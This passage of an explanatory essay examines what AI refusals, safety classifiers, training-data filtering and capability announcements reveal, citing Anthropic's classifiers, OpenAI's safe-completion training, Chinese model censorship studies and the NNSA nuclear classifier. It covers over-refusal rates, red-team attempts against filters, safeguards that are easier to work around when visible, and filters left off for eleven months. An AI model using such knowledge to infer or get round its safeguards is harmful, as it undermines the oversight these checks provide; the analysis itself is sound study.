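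| Harmless requests blocked | About 3,800 | About 500 |
| Likelihood ratio of a block | 250 | 1,900 |
| Probability that a blocked request was forbidden | 2.4% | 16% |

With the newer filter, about 3,300 fewer people get an unnecessary refusal. But a refusal is now much stronger evidence that the request came close to something Anthropic considers dangerous. Customers push AI companies to refuse more selectively by complaining about needless refusals or switching to a competitor, much as courts push governments to choose their lawsuits carefully.

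The rate for ordinary users with forbidden questions might be higher or lower than 95 per cent, since all the attempts in the test were artificial and hostile. Anthropic does not give a comparable figure for the newer system, but it reports that testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

A block is also much weaker evidence that a question is forbidden when the question is harder. The technical paper on the first filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, which tests PhD-level science. If the filters catch 95 per cent of forbidden questions in both cases, a forbidden question is about 63 times as likely to be blocked as a permitted one at the easier level, but less than 4 times as likely at the harder level. If one question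 in 100 is forbidden, a block raises the probability to 39 per cent for an easier question but only to about 4 per cent for a harder one. An expert, who could make the most use of a hint, therefore gets a weaker one. This may change, because larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes in the paper's tests.

A company can also deliberately make its refusals less revealing. Anthropic sets its filters to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, cites an early figure from Anthropic that the filter triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If the rate were 5 per cent, and one session in 10,000 involved something forbidden, only about one block in 500 would be justified. Anthropic's main purpose was to miss fewer dangerous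 requests, but so many false alarms also make each block weaker evidence that a request was dangerous.

Anthropic made the blocks less disruptive by passing many blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Fallbacks*, a software guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the system marks such a request as refused, but that another Claude model can usually still answer it. When it does, the user learns that Anthropic is cautious about using its strongest model on that subject, not that the information itself is off limits.

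At first, users couldn't tell when some of Fable 5's safeguards had affected their results. Anthropic made these safeguards visible after complaints. In a statement from its developer account, reposted under the heading *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms.

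### What a partial answer gives away

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), describes a way of training models to give as much of an answer as is safe, rather than either answering fully or refusing. The researchers were dissatisfied with training that taught a model to judge the user's intent. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, answered one request for technical information but refused another for the same information because it sounded more suspicious. The refusal therefore depended more on the wording than on the information requested.

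The new method judges the reply instead of the request. During training, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*, and the reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The reward in this kind of training is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. To use invented numbers, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety earns a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while a general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1 and earn 0.6. The training therefore favours partial answers. The model learns to answer fully when a request is harmless, to stay general when the subject is restricted, and otherwise to decline with a short reason and a safer alternative. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.

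A partial answer reveals less than a refusal if the model also gives partial answers to harmless questions. Suppose 100 people each ask one question about a restricted subject, and ten of the questions call for dangerous details. A model that refuses those ten and answers the other 90 in full shows which questions were dangerous. If it instead gives only a general overview in reply to 40 questions, including those ten, a person who gets an overview has a 25 per cent chance of having asked a dangerous question. The other 30 people who get an overview lose details that would have done no harm.

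A partial answer can also reveal what the model is withholding, but only to readers who know what a complete answer normally includes. A chemist can notice that one step is vaguer than the rest, much as a reader with two copies of a document can see what a reviewer cut. A beginner probably won't. A model can avoid leaving such a gap by being equally general throughout. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a model to describe car thieves' methods only in a broad overview of commonly known ones. Such an overview doesn't show which of the omitted details mattered.

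Explaining a refusal can also reveal what is sensitive. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5 declined a request and listed the kinds of detail it would not provide. The user had already asked for those details by name, so the list revealed nothing new. If it had included a detail the user had not thought of, it would have drawn attention to that detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adding an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. This would be more useful to an honest user, but it requires care not to introduce such details in the explanation.

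Yuan and colleagues tested their method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made replies safer when a request could have had a good or a bad purpose, but made little difference to safety when the request was plainly malicious. The researchers did not measure what users could infer from a partial answer.

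### Where the comparison with governments fails

Suppressing a text can confirm that it is accurate only if the censor is able to judge its accuracy. The Energy Department could compare Morland's article with real warheads, but a language model may have nothing reliable to compare its draft with. A filter checks whether a draft resembles forbidden material, not whether its instructions would work. If it blocks a draft full of mistakes, a user who takes the block as a sign of accuracy will be misled.

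A refusal may only mean that the model lacks information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, sorts refusals into error messages, fixed stock replies and refusals that the model generates itself. Some of the generated refusals did not look like censorship, because the model only stated that it had no information about the person.

Models also differ in how selectively they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three models from one developer on hazardous and harmless biological records. One model refused hazardous records 2.2 times as often as harmless ones, and another 11.5 times as often. If one record in ten is hazardous, a refusal by the first model raises the probability that a record is hazardous from 10 to 20 per cent, and a refusal by the second raises it to 56 per cent. The third model rejected only one record, a harmless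 one, because it contained invalid codes. The paper describes a refusal as "correlated with hazard rather than a hazard determination".

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of a test for bias between nationalities, reports 154 confirmed refusals, all from one model, Llama 3.1. Other models answered the same prompts. Someone who had used only Llama might have concluded that the questions were sensitive, when the refusals were mostly a peculiarity of that model.

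A refusal also takes a company far less effort than a lawsuit takes a government. A filter can refuse thousands of requests an hour without anyone at the company reading them. No official vouches for the result, so it lacks the credibility that Judge Haynsworth thought an official's word gave a newspaper story. A refusal from a filter that government specialists helped build, such as Anthropic's classifier for nuclear questions, is closer to an official reaction.

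An AI company has a harder time staying silent than a government agency does. The Energy Department can order its employees not to comment on nuclear weapons, and most of the public will hardly notice. A chatbot that refused every question about chemistry or disease would fail the students, nurses and factory workers among its millions of users. But the same scale lets researchers ask thousands of questions and count the refusals, and the pattern can be informative even when a single reply is not.

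### Refusals that follow a government's sensitivities

The clearest patterns of refusal appear when Chinese models are asked about politics. In 2023, China issued rules that require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

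Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each where possible. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at different rates: BaiChuan 60 per cent, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

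The American models are the baseline, as clear satellite images were for the blurred bases. Their answers show that a model can handle the questions, so technical difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the refusals. Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese training data could explain the gap. Every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups mostly closed.

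This is good evidence that the refusals follow what the government considers sensitive, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused them. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules took effect and refused least, which fits that explanation, but it also came from an academic project, which might be why it refused less. The researchers chose many of the questions because censors had deleted posts or blocked Wikipedia pages on the same subjects, so they showed that the models refuse on subjects already known to be sensitive, but not that refusals would reveal an unknown one.

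Some refusals would have misled anyone looking for new sensitivities. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. An observer who took every refusal seriously might have suspected that the government was hiding something there.

False answers hide information better than refusals do. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, since models also give false answers about subjects that appear rarely in their training data.

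*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics and looked for omissions as well as refusals. Sometimes the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", from which users could see that a filter had been triggered, but an omission gives them no such sign.

Chinese models differ in what they refuse. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,030 prompts about censored subjects. The model clearly refused only 13, most of them about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. These refusals point to one of the government's greatest sensitivities more precisely than BaiChuan's refusal of most political questions does. But they reveal almost nothing about the thousands of other censored subjects on which QwQ gave some kind of answer.

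Models can also refuse requests that are sensitive to governments with no authority over them. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. The board sent the requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the person asking.

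If requests were split equally between the two groups of countries, 71 per cent of refusals would concern the restrictive group. A single refusal is therefore modest evidence that a country restricts criticism. The models' explanations were weaker evidence. When asked for flyers criticising Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

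The board could not tell whether the difference came from the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. This suggests that the models had encountered the material in training, which makes the training data a plausible cause. If such material also affects what models refuse, a refusal could reflect what a government considers sensitive even though nobody at the company had decided to follow that government's wishes.

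## What developers reveal when they withhold AI knowledge and capabilities

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they process an enormous collection of text. Developers can search that collection for hazardous documents and leave them out, because a model has less to refuse if it never learned the dangerous material.

### Leaving material out of the training data

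In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons, using closely related published science as a harmless stand-in. The first stage of their filter searched every training document for terms that an AI model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent of the training documents passed this search and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples checked the rest and removed those it classified as too close to the subject.

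The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8 per cent of the main collection. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing a set of options to compare. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models whose knowledge of it the researchers had tried to suppress after training. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the conversation, for example in a search result.

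The team also tried something like decoys. It had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the false versions into some models' training data. This did little to lower the models' test scores and often raised those of filtered models. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What a missing subject tells a reader

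Developers of biological models, which learn from genes or proteins instead of ordinary text, also filter their training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, but not bacteria.

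The exclusion is a weak attention signal, because anyone able to use a genome model already knows that viruses cause disease. It is also too broad to help a reader find the most dangerous viruses. To study filtering in protein models, Maiwald and colleagues defined a series of exclusions, each narrower than the last. The table uses invented numbers to show how much more a narrow exclusion would reveal if a developer published it. In this example, a collection contains 10,000 viruses, ten of them could cause a catastrophe, and every exclusion covers those ten.

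| Viruses left out | Number left out | Chance that one of them is among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| All viruses | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Those that infect eukaryotes, as for Evo 2 | 4,000 | 0.25% |
| Those that infect humans | 500 | 2% |
| A selected list of dangerous ones | 20 | 50% |

The results from Maiwald and colleagues suggest that gaps in a model's abilities are a poor guide to danger for an outsider. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made their largest models worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, and hardly changed performance on other proteins. But most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had handled unusually well. For some other families the loss was close to zero, although the filter had removed them too. A gap showed up only where the model would otherwise have done well, and the researchers could measure it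 only because they had trained unfiltered models as a baseline.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found that this leaves traces, which could be used to detect the removal with over 90 per cent accuracy.

The protection lasts only as long as the missing data are hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues could restore their models' lost performance with about $80 of computing because they already had the excluded proteins. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good data may be the main obstacle for someone who wants to misuse a language model. They published their code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text "in an abundance of caution". An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge had a similar worry in 1944, when he objected to a science fiction story because it gathered scattered public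 information in one place.

A developer's public statement of what it excludes from training data most resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's 1948 rule, which closed whole areas of research on the heaviest elements without identifying the results that mattered. But the Commission kept information from people, while a developer who filters training data keeps it only from the model, and people can still read the papers. The developer is also not reacting to anyone's claim, so the exclusion cannot confirm one.

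Following the Commission's example, a developer could publish the broad category and keep the list of terms or organisms private. Developers have tended to disclose less than that. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said they filtered their training data, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the results. A company could publish the amount and the test results without revealing the list.

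### Nuclear warning signs for a private company

Filtering is harder when the people who know which details are dangerous are not allowed to say. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The secure setting mattered because, under the department's no-comment policy, officials could not tell an engineer without a clearance whether one of Claude's answers was correct.

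After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. The staff used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

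A warning sign can be useful without containing the secret. In the earlier example of a secret aircraft that can land on water, the ministry could ask a chatbot company to watch for people who keep asking where the aircraft can land. The company might then catch a spy without learning that the aircraft has floats, information that the ministry's own classifiers need.

To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, so the agency did not have to share secret documents or the company its users' conversations. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, then Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

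These figures are consistent only if almost three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 80. If one in 1,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, such a classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. The perfect score on harmless prompts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and in real use the actual classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless.

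Anthropic's account describes the indicators and the prompts but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Even repeating it would not reveal how many dangerous conversations the NNSA failed to anticipate, because the prompts were based on the agency's examples and the classifier on its indicators. A high score therefore shows that the classifier recognises what the agency had already thought of.

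The NNSA's checking of labels somewhat resembled Charles Hansen's contest, in which the Energy Department would have picked the winning bomb design by classifying it. Whenever the NNSA corrected a label, Anthropic's staff learned something about which conversations officials considered worrying. But the agency wasn't judging whether a design would work, and it gave its answers privately to one partner.

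The indicators work much like a classification guide, since they let other people apply an expert's decision thousands of times. The main difference is that a guide may have to state the secret, as the entry Ray Kidder quoted to Hans Bethe did. The people affected also differ. Someone chatting with Claude cannot see the indicators or ask an official about them, and so is closer to the outsiders for whom Theodore Kenyon spoke in 1957, although a flag is much less serious than a court order.

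Anthropic initially used the classifier to monitor some conversations. If a flag only sends a conversation for review and does not change the reply, the user learns nothing from it.

Precise lists like this one are best shared privately, because only a few organisations need them. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards. If ten organisations had the list and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 1 per cent. At the same rate, the wartime censors' list, which went to more than 13,000 recipients, would almost certainly have leaked.

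### Announcing a dangerous ability

Companies also tell the public when they think a model has become dangerous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

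On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra was the first model to reach the level. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

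How much outsiders should learn from a company's statement depends on how readily the company would make it if the danger were not real. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three statements. In each case, an outsider starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability.

| Statement | Probability if the model has the ability | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
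|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning to investors that people could misuse the company's models | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 31% |
| "We cannot rule out that the model has the ability" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 50% |
| "The model has the ability" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 89% |

Anthropic made the first kind of statement in October 2026, while preparing to go public. Its filing warned that people could use its models to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and that its safeguards could fail, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such a filing, so the warning reveals little about any one model. OpenAI's September statement is more informative, partly because acting on it meant delays and restrictions. But 0.05 may be too low for a company that also wants customers to know how capable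 its model is.

The argument against announcing such an ability is that criminals and hostile governments learn about it too. Some may have doubted that an AI system could do this work, and now they know that at least one company thinks it has built one that can. This may persuade them to seek access to the model or invest in their own. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* says that in November OpenAI reported a rise in attempts to misuse AI. The announcements could have contributed, but more capable models would attract more misuse anyway, so the rise alone doesn't show how much was due to publicity.

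OpenAI, however, said that the public and security specialists should know about a possible shift in what AI can do. Its rules require stronger safeguards at the Critical level, both during development and before release. After it announced that Astra might have reached that level, journalists, customers and legislators could ask whether the safeguards were in place. Companies that run important software also had time to prepare.

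The closest parallel is the secret 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, which excluded the American public while the Soviets thought of the weapon on their own. Rival AI developers are likewise likely to pursue cybersecurity whether or not OpenAI discusses it. But the 1949 debate took place before anyone had built the weapon, whereas OpenAI had already built Astra when it announced that the model might be at the Critical level. Outsiders could therefore influence the model's release but not the decision to create it.

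The oversight also depends heavily on trusting OpenAI, which set the threshold, ran the tests it reported and decided that Astra had crossed it. Astra scored 100 per cent on one test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, but the sample was small. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and safety organisations would also test the model, which would give outsiders better evidence.

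On balance, the case for announcing is stronger, because the statement gave people a specific commitment to check. It also gave adversaries a general fact, but they could probably have guessed it, since OpenAI had already treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February.

The reasoning is different for specific flaws. In one test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI published the number and said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. This is the reverse of the *Chicago Tribune* case, in which the Navy feared that the Japanese would learn their codes were insecure and change them. OpenAI wants the maintainers to fix the flaws before attackers learn how to exploit them, so it can give the maintainers the details privately and not comment on those details in public until the fix is out.

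Even publishing only the number of flaws found in a program can draw some attention to it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, on November 5, it reported previously unknown flaws in two programs: 81 high-severity ones in the Firefox browser and 588 in the Linux operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing another outlet, says that the owners had patched them all, but NDTV says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had only begun to release fixes. If some flaws were still open, attackers could infer from the totals that those programs were worth searching. Both were already popular targets, so the totals probably added little.

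### Thresholds that outsiders can read

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapons and covers models that a well-funded team could use to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

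The thresholds include no substance, organism or technique, but the second shows that Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier to new weapons. An adversary could treat this as advice about what to look for in a model, though it is too general to help them develop a weapon.

Outsiders can also compare versions of a published safety policy to see whether the company has loosened its requirements. A Russian technology site reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that the higher threshold previously covered models that significantly help attackers, and described the new version as a relaxation.

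Anthropic faces a problem like the one the Atomic Energy Commission had when it tried to write a public rule for outsiders. Adversaries can learn more about which abilities matter from a precise threshold, but a vague one makes it easier for the company to decide, after testing a powerful model, that it has not crossed the threshold.

Promising to report on thresholds also makes silence informative. If a company has committed to assessing its models regularly and then omits one threshold from a report, readers will suspect bad news, as Grossman's buyers do when a box of apples has no label. A no-comment policy would prevent this inference but defeat the purpose of the reports.

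Anthropic's compromise is to publish its risk reports with some passages removed and to seek outside reviewers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of the February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version, and that they try to indicate where their conclusions rely on unpublished evidence. Their role resembles that of a judge who reads sealed court filings in private, except that a judge can order the government to disclose more and METR has no such power over Anthropic. METR can, however, tell the public how the hidden evidence affected its opinion, an explanation that the first judge in Harriet Phillippi's case did not give her.

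*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) covered the most embarrassing finding in the August 2026 report. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not worked on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, according to the Russian report. Anthropic published the failure months after discovering it, so the disclosure gave attackers little they could use, but it let readers see a mistake that the company might otherwise have kept quiet.

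Disclosure carries more risk when a company explains an individual decision. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic described in September how its systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. The company named the virus and the properties the researchers wanted to change. It acknowledged that such work could lead to vaccines, but was suspicious partly because the research would take place at a military institute. These details help readers judge whether the block was fair, but they also show which line of research worried the company. Readers could still have judged most of its reasoning if it had omitted the virus's name and the properties.

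### Opening a capability in stages

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security specialists more access in two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the Blue tier offered GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its cybersecurity safeguards. The Red tier offered a model that OpenAI had trained specially for "authorized vulnerability research" and similar work. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers, and the rest were to get access over the following weeks.

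The tiers resemble security clearances, and anyone without access can infer from them that OpenAI is withholding something from ordinary users. OpenAI has also stated that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Unlike an official cleared to read particular documents, a Red customer receives a model that can produce new information on request. OpenAI therefore cannot review all of that information in advance, as a classification officer can, and has to vet the customers and monitor what they do.

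O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version closer to a guide with a classified supplement. A developer could train a model on filtered data, store the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The developer could then inspect each entry, although the model might still combine harmless entries into something dangerous, as readers could with the affidavits in the *Progressive* case.

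Some security researchers complain that even the Blue tier is too restrictive. According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, they argue that it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. By contrast, the farmers and rescue workers who had to use coarse satellite images of Israel were not competing with anyone who had sharper ones.
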